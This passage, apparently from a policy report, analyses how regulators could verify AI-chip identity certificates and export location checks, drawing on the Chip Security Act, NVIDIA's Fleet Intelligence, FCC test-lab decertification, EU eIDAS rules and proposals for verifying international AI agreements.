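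The act forbids false statements and certifications to Commerce in connection with exports, and a general criminal statute covers knowingly false statements to any federal agency. It is unclear whether either law would cover a false device identity certificate, because the factory signs it for whoever checks the chip later and doesn't send it to Commerce. A regulator could remove the doubt by requiring a named company officer to declare every quarter how many identities each factory certified, how many chips it shipped and which keys had leaked. A total the officer knew was wrong would be a false statement to the government, even if nobody could prove who had signed the surplus certificates.

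Prosecutors have to prove what somebody knew, so these legal powers work slowly and suit fraud better than carelessness. In an emergency such as eMudhra's weak keys, a regulator would still have to rely on its acceptance list.

### The Chip Security Act in December 2026

In early December 2026, Congress was close to passing a law that would require location checks on exported AI chips. Members of both parties had introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The Senate bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require that chips have a mechanism for verifying their location. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the House bill 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*.

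Its supporters then tried to attach it to the yearly defence bill, which Congress always passes. The Senate's version already included it by November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reported that on 3 December the last congressional leader whose consent it needed agreed to keep it in the final package. Congress had not yet published the package or voted on it.

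The House bill's sponsor, Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, had offered a detailed version on 28 June. The final text may differ, though Eastland's sources spoke of minimal changes during the negotiations. Under the June version, Commerce would report to Congress within 210 days, propose rules within 270 days and finish them within a year. From then on, every covered chip sent abroad would need a "chip security mechanism" that allows a reliable check on whether somebody has diverted it to a forbidden country. Commerce could accept several kinds:

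- regular inspections or inventories at the customer's site
- regular declarations that all the chips are accounted for, made by an American company, its subsidiary or another firm that Commerce considers reliable
- location checks by a server that sends signals to the chip and waits for a reply
- any other method that shows "with significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip

The declarations that Huizenga calls "attestations" are a company's statements about its stock, not reports signed by a chip. Identity certificates and signing keys do not appear in the text. Commerce would have no express duty to check who guards NVIDIA's root key, how many identities a factory certifies, or how quickly the company revokes a stolen identity.

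### Why a location check needs an honest issuer

The third mechanism would nevertheless depend on identity keys. In the usual design, described by Brass and Aarne in *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), a server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends it back. The server measures the time *t* between sending and receiving. No signal travels faster than light, so the distance to the chip is at most

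*d* = *c* × *t* / 2,

where *c* is about 300 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets the reply after 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 750 kilometres away, which rules out mainland China. Slow networks and slow signing only make *t* longer, so a chip can seem farther away than it is but never nearer.

The server's timing check locates the device holding the private key, which may not be the GPU. If a smuggler copies the key onto a laptop in Singapore, the laptop will answer in time while the GPU works in Shenzhen. The same happens if the factory certified a key that was never in a chip.

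Some of the powers in the June version could help Commerce deal with this. Commerce could keep a record of every covered chip abroad, with its location and user, and demand the necessary information from anyone involved in designing, making or selling the chip. This power is probably broad enough for Commerce to obtain a list of device identities, if it argues that it needs them to tell chips apart. Commerce could also require chipmakers to report mechanism failures and tampering with chips. Breaking any of these rules would count as a breach of export law and carry the penalties for one.

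The act would not apply to chips in the United States, and it would not direct Commerce to impose a kill switch or a location mechanism that requires hardware changes. A company that only fabricates chips for others would be exempt from the mechanism requirement, so a regulator would need another legal basis to inspect key handling at a contractor's factory. Commerce could also waive the rules if it found, with other departments, that they unduly burdened American competitiveness and that other export powers could not solve the problem.

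As reported, none of the measures that accompanied the act regulates identity certificates. The AI Overwatch Act would restrict sales of advanced chips to China, and the Match Act concerns chipmaking equipment. Commerce's interim rule of 16 November addresses Chinese developers who rent computing power abroad.

### NVIDIA's answer to Congress

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which NVIDIA is a member, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor, said that NVIDIA representatives had told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this", though never in writing. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that NVIDIA did not respond to requests to confirm his account.

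NVIDIA announced stricter export compliance on 30 November, the day before its chief executive was due to testify to House committees behind closed doors. It would require smaller cloud companies outside the United States (neoclouds) to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which customers can use to prove the identity and location of their GPUs when Commerce audits them. Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony* reported that the software covered more than 100,000 GPUs at the time. At $40,000 each, 100,000 GPUs would be worth $4 billion, less than 4% of NVIDIA's data-centre revenue in one quarter.

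According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), Fleet Intelligence uses an open-source program on the customer's servers to collect data and send it to a cloud service run by NVIDIA. For the two newest chip generations, it also includes cryptographic attestation. NVIDIA had not announced when foreign neoclouds would have to start using it or how the company would verify locations during an audit.

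Pressure from Congress led NVIDIA to act before any law had passed. A regulator in a country that accounts for a small share of NVIDIA's sales could hardly have done the same. But NVIDIA would also run the service that collects the results, so the Commerce Department would need its own verifier and some independent check on the chip identities to detect a mistake or a lie by NVIDIA.

### Striking off test laboratories

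A regulator can also act against the bodies that vouch for a product. Phones and other wireless devices need authorisation from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) before they can be sold in the United States. The FCC relies on outside laboratories to test the devices and certification bodies to approve them, and it recognises both in advance.

In May 2025 the FCC barred laboratories and certification bodies owned or directed by certain entities that the US government considers untrustworthy, including foreign adversary governments. The rule took effect in early September. On 8 September the FCC (2025) opened proceedings against seven laboratories that it said the Chinese government owned or controlled. The recognition of four more laboratories had already expired. Two had not asked to renew it, and the FCC refused the other two.

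By the end of the month, the FCC's notices had affected 15 companies (Cooley, *FCC Acts in Campaign Against ‘Bad’ Equipment Test Labs*, 2025). The FCC then issued orders withdrawing recognition (EMC Directory, *FCC Moves to Withdraw Recognition of Certain China-Linked Testing Laboratories*). Five of the first seven laboratories asked it to reconsider. One argued that a German firm in fact controlled it (Broadband Breakfast, *Chinese Testing Labs Oppose FCC Decertification*, 2025). By 30 April 2026, the FCC had withdrawn or refused recognition in 23 cases, a total it gives without a breakdown (FCC, 2026).

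The FCC mentioned no false test report in either announcement. It acted on the laboratories' ties alone, as browser makers did with TrustCor, but its process suits a public authority better. It had written the disqualifying tie into a rule beforehand, and it gave each laboratory notice and a chance to reply. The drawback is that the rule treats careful and careless laboratories alike if they have the same owner.

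In April 2026 the FCC proposed to go further and stop recognising laboratories in any country that has no reciprocal agreement with the United States, phasing them out over two years. This would penalise laboratories for their government's trade relations, regardless of who owns them.

The FCC could remove these laboratories from its approved list with little disruption, because manufacturers can send their next device to another one. Chip owners can't replace NVIDIA in the same way. The case is therefore a better model for controlling the auditors who inspect a chip factory, or an outside operator who signs chip identities there, than for controlling NVIDIA itself. The FCC's other reforms would also suit such auditors and operators. It now requires laboratories to disclose where they test and how many people do the testing, and it is setting up confidential channels for insiders to report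 violations.

Certifying the chip itself would give a regulator more power over the chipmaker. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, whose main duties apply from December 2027, lets national authorities order an insecure digital product off the market. Makers must already report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. The highest fine is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. For NVIDIA, 2.5% would be about $10.8 billion if its turnover were four times its data-centre revenue in the October quarter. The act contains no rules on how many identities a chip may have or who must witness a key ceremony. If a factory leaked keys, an authority could argue that its GPUs were insecure, but it would have to establish this after the leak.

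### European certificates that browsers must recognise

The EU has also used its legal powers to make companies accept certificates. Its revised regulation on electronic identification, known as eIDAS, came into force in May 2024. Article 45 requires browser makers to recognise and technically support qualified website authentication certificates (QWACs), which identify the person or company behind a site, and to show that identity in a user-friendly way. National authorities supervise the CAs that issue QWACs.

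Article 45 also rules out mandatory requirements for the certificates beyond those in the regulation. Article 45a allows a browser maker to take precautions against particular certificates only if it has substantiated concerns about a security breach or a loss of integrity. The browser maker must inform the European Commission and the national supervisor. If the supervisor investigates and does not withdraw the certificates' status, it asks the browser maker to end the precautions.

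Several hundred researchers signed an open letter against the draft in November 2023. They feared that a government could intercept traffic throughout the EU by having a CA under its supervision certify a key for any website, and that browser makers would need official consent to remove the CA. Mozilla and other companies made similar objections. Browser makers also worried that they could no longer demand more than the official standards, as they had done with Certificate Transparency. DigiNotar was an awkward precedent for the EU because it had issued qualified signature certificates under Dutch supervision and passed the audits for them.

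The Commission replied that the critics had misread the aim. In a statement on adopting the regulation, it said that browsers had to support QWACs only to display the identity of a site's owner, and that they could still secure connections and check domain names in the way they considered best. The regulation's preamble contains a similar assurance.

A specification from ETSI, the European standards body, allows a website to use two certificates. An ordinary one, from a certificate authority (CA) in the browser's root store, secures the connection. The other, a qualified website authentication certificate (QWAC), is a separate file tied to the first by a signature, and the browser uses it only to display the owner's name. If a government has a false QWAC issued, the browser may show the wrong company's name, but the attacker still needs a certificate from an accepted CA to impersonate the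 site.

Google also continued to enforce its own rules on European CAs. Netlock and Firmaprofesional are qualified providers in their home countries, yet Google set cut-off dates for their website certificates in 2025 and 2026. Neither case directly tested Article 45a, because nobody is known to have invoked it. A harder case would be a European CA like TrustCor, whose ties looked suspicious but whose certificates were faultless. A browser maker that refused to display that CA's QWACs would struggle to show a breach or a loss of integrity.

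A trade agreement could put a chip regulator in the same position by obliging it to recognise certificates from another country's chipmakers. The regulator could copy the engineers' solution by accepting the foreign certificate as a statement of who made the chip, for example for customs purposes, while still requiring a log entry or an inspection before counting the chip as verified.

### Kazakhstan's root certificate

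Kazakhstan tried to get around browser makers. In 2015 its government asked Mozilla to include a state root certificate in Firefox, without success. In July 2019 internet providers in the capital began telling customers to install a root certificate themselves or risk losing access to some sites. The providers' equipment could then intercept a connection to a site such as Facebook, sign a false certificate during the connection, and read the traffic. Browsers normally accept a root that users add by hand, because companies and schools use such roots on their own networks.

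Raman, Evdokimov and colleagues, in *Investigating Large Scale HTTPS Interception in Kazakhstan* (2020), found that the interception system targeted at least 37 domains, most of them social networks and communication services. The government stopped the interception in early August 2019 and described it as a test. On 21 August Google, Mozilla and Apple blocked the root certificate, so their browsers rejected it even on computers whose owners had installed it. The interception had already stopped, but the block made repeating it less useful. When Kazakhstan tried again with a new root in December 2020, browser makers blocked that one too.

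Kazakhstan could block websites but had no way to make Chrome trust a certificate, and most of its citizens used foreign browsers. Russia was better placed because a Russian company, Yandex, made its own browser. When sanctions made it hard for Russian sites to buy certificates abroad in 2022, Russia set up a state CA, and Yandex's browser accepted its root certificate. Other major browsers did not. A state with its own verification software could likewise accept chips that everyone else refuses, and require its own data centres to use them.

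### The chipmaker's own government

Kazakhstan needed false certificates because it had no power over the companies that issued real ones, but a chipmaker's home state does have power over the chipmaker. In February 2016 an American court ordered Apple to help the FBI unlock a dead gunman's iPhone by writing and signing a special version of its software, since the phone would run only software that Apple had signed. Apple refused. The government dropped the case in March after finding another way into the phone, so no higher court decided whether it could compel a signature. An order to approve special firmware for one customer's GPUs would raise much the same question, and if the order were secret, outsiders might never learn whether the company had complied.

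Governments have also used vendors without a court order. For decades the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and read the messages of many governments that bought the machines. These customers probably assumed a Swiss supplier was neutral.

A chipmaker's home state may also protect it. Lau and colleagues cite a New York Times report that Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based NVIDIA customer suspected of smuggling. The case went to the Justice Department after NVIDIA's lawyers contacted the agents. Commerce said it had followed proper procedure, and in November 2026 it put Megaspeed on its list of restricted companies. That month, President Trump and Vice President Vance pressed NVIDIA's directors to reinstate its chief executive, who had resigned, which they did. Although none of this shows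 that anyone falsified a certificate, a foreign regulator that found surplus identities would have to expect the American government to take NVIDIA's side.

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned NVIDIA over alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip that NVIDIA had weakened to comply with American export rules. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips, and claims by unnamed American experts that NVIDIA's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It asked NVIDIA for an explanation and supporting documents, but published no technical evidence.

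NVIDIA denied that its chips had backdoors. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, published a post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* He argued that a built-in kill switch would help hackers and hostile states. Within weeks, several news organisations reported that Chinese authorities were discouraging companies from buying the H20.

Commercial motives may have played a part, since China wants its companies to buy Chinese chips. Still, the regulator's question was a fair one to ask an issuer, and NVIDIA had no good way to answer it. An attestation shows that a GPU runs firmware that NVIDIA approved, which does not reassure someone who suspects NVIDIA. An outside laboratory could find a backdoor by examining the firmware and monitoring what the chip sends over the network, but it could not prove that none exists.

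The Chip Security Act may deepen such suspicions even though the June version avoids kill switches. A buyer in a third country would need its GPUs to respond to an American server, or an American company to vouch for them. A buyer with nothing to hide from the US government can tolerate that, but a rival government will see a law requiring the tracking it complained about in 2025.

How far a foreign regulator can rely on NVIDIA's certificates therefore depends on what it wants to check. If Malaysia wants to know whether GPUs have been sent on to China, the American government probably also wants the identities to be accurate. If China wants to count the GPUs in American data centres under a treaty, the United States is the party being inspected. It could order NVIDIA to hide chips, so China could place little reliance on the certificates without some other check that it trusts.

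### What verification proposals assume about chipmakers

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way for states to verify agreements on AI. Firmware on AI chips would occasionally save a copy of the model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) held in memory. Inspectors could later retrieve the copies and compare them with the developer's account of its training runs. Monitoring the chip supply chain would prevent anyone from collecting a large stock of untracked chips.

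Both the saving and the production records depend on the chipmaker. If it signs firmware that skips the saving on some chips, those chips can train a forbidden model without leaving a trace. If it leaves 10,000 GPUs out of the production records, nobody will know to check them. Attestation cannot reveal a chip that never responds, so the number of certified chips is only a lower limit on how many exist. Somebody would have to compare the records with the factory's inputs and outputs.

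*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) takes a more cautious approach, describing six largely independent ways to check compliance. Only one relies on security features built into the AI chips. Two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and the other three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. If the chipmaker's features turn out to be compromised, the other methods could still catch a violation. Much of the technology does not exist yet or has never faced a determined attacker.

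Using separate devices shifts the problem to their makers. The inspected state will fear that the device is being used to spy on it, and the inspecting state will fear that its rival has tampered with the device. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, who proposed "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees" in 2025, want to put an auditable security processor and the AI chip together in a tamper-evident enclosure. They favour open designs that rival states can examine. The states would still have to check that the factory followed the design, for instance by picking finished devices at random and taking some apart.

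Each state could have its own operator on the production line, and a chip's identity would be accepted only if both operators had signed for it. Either operator could still refuse to sign for genuine chips, so the two states would have to agree in advance on who settles such disputes. The signatures would not reveal chips made in a second factory that one state had kept secret.
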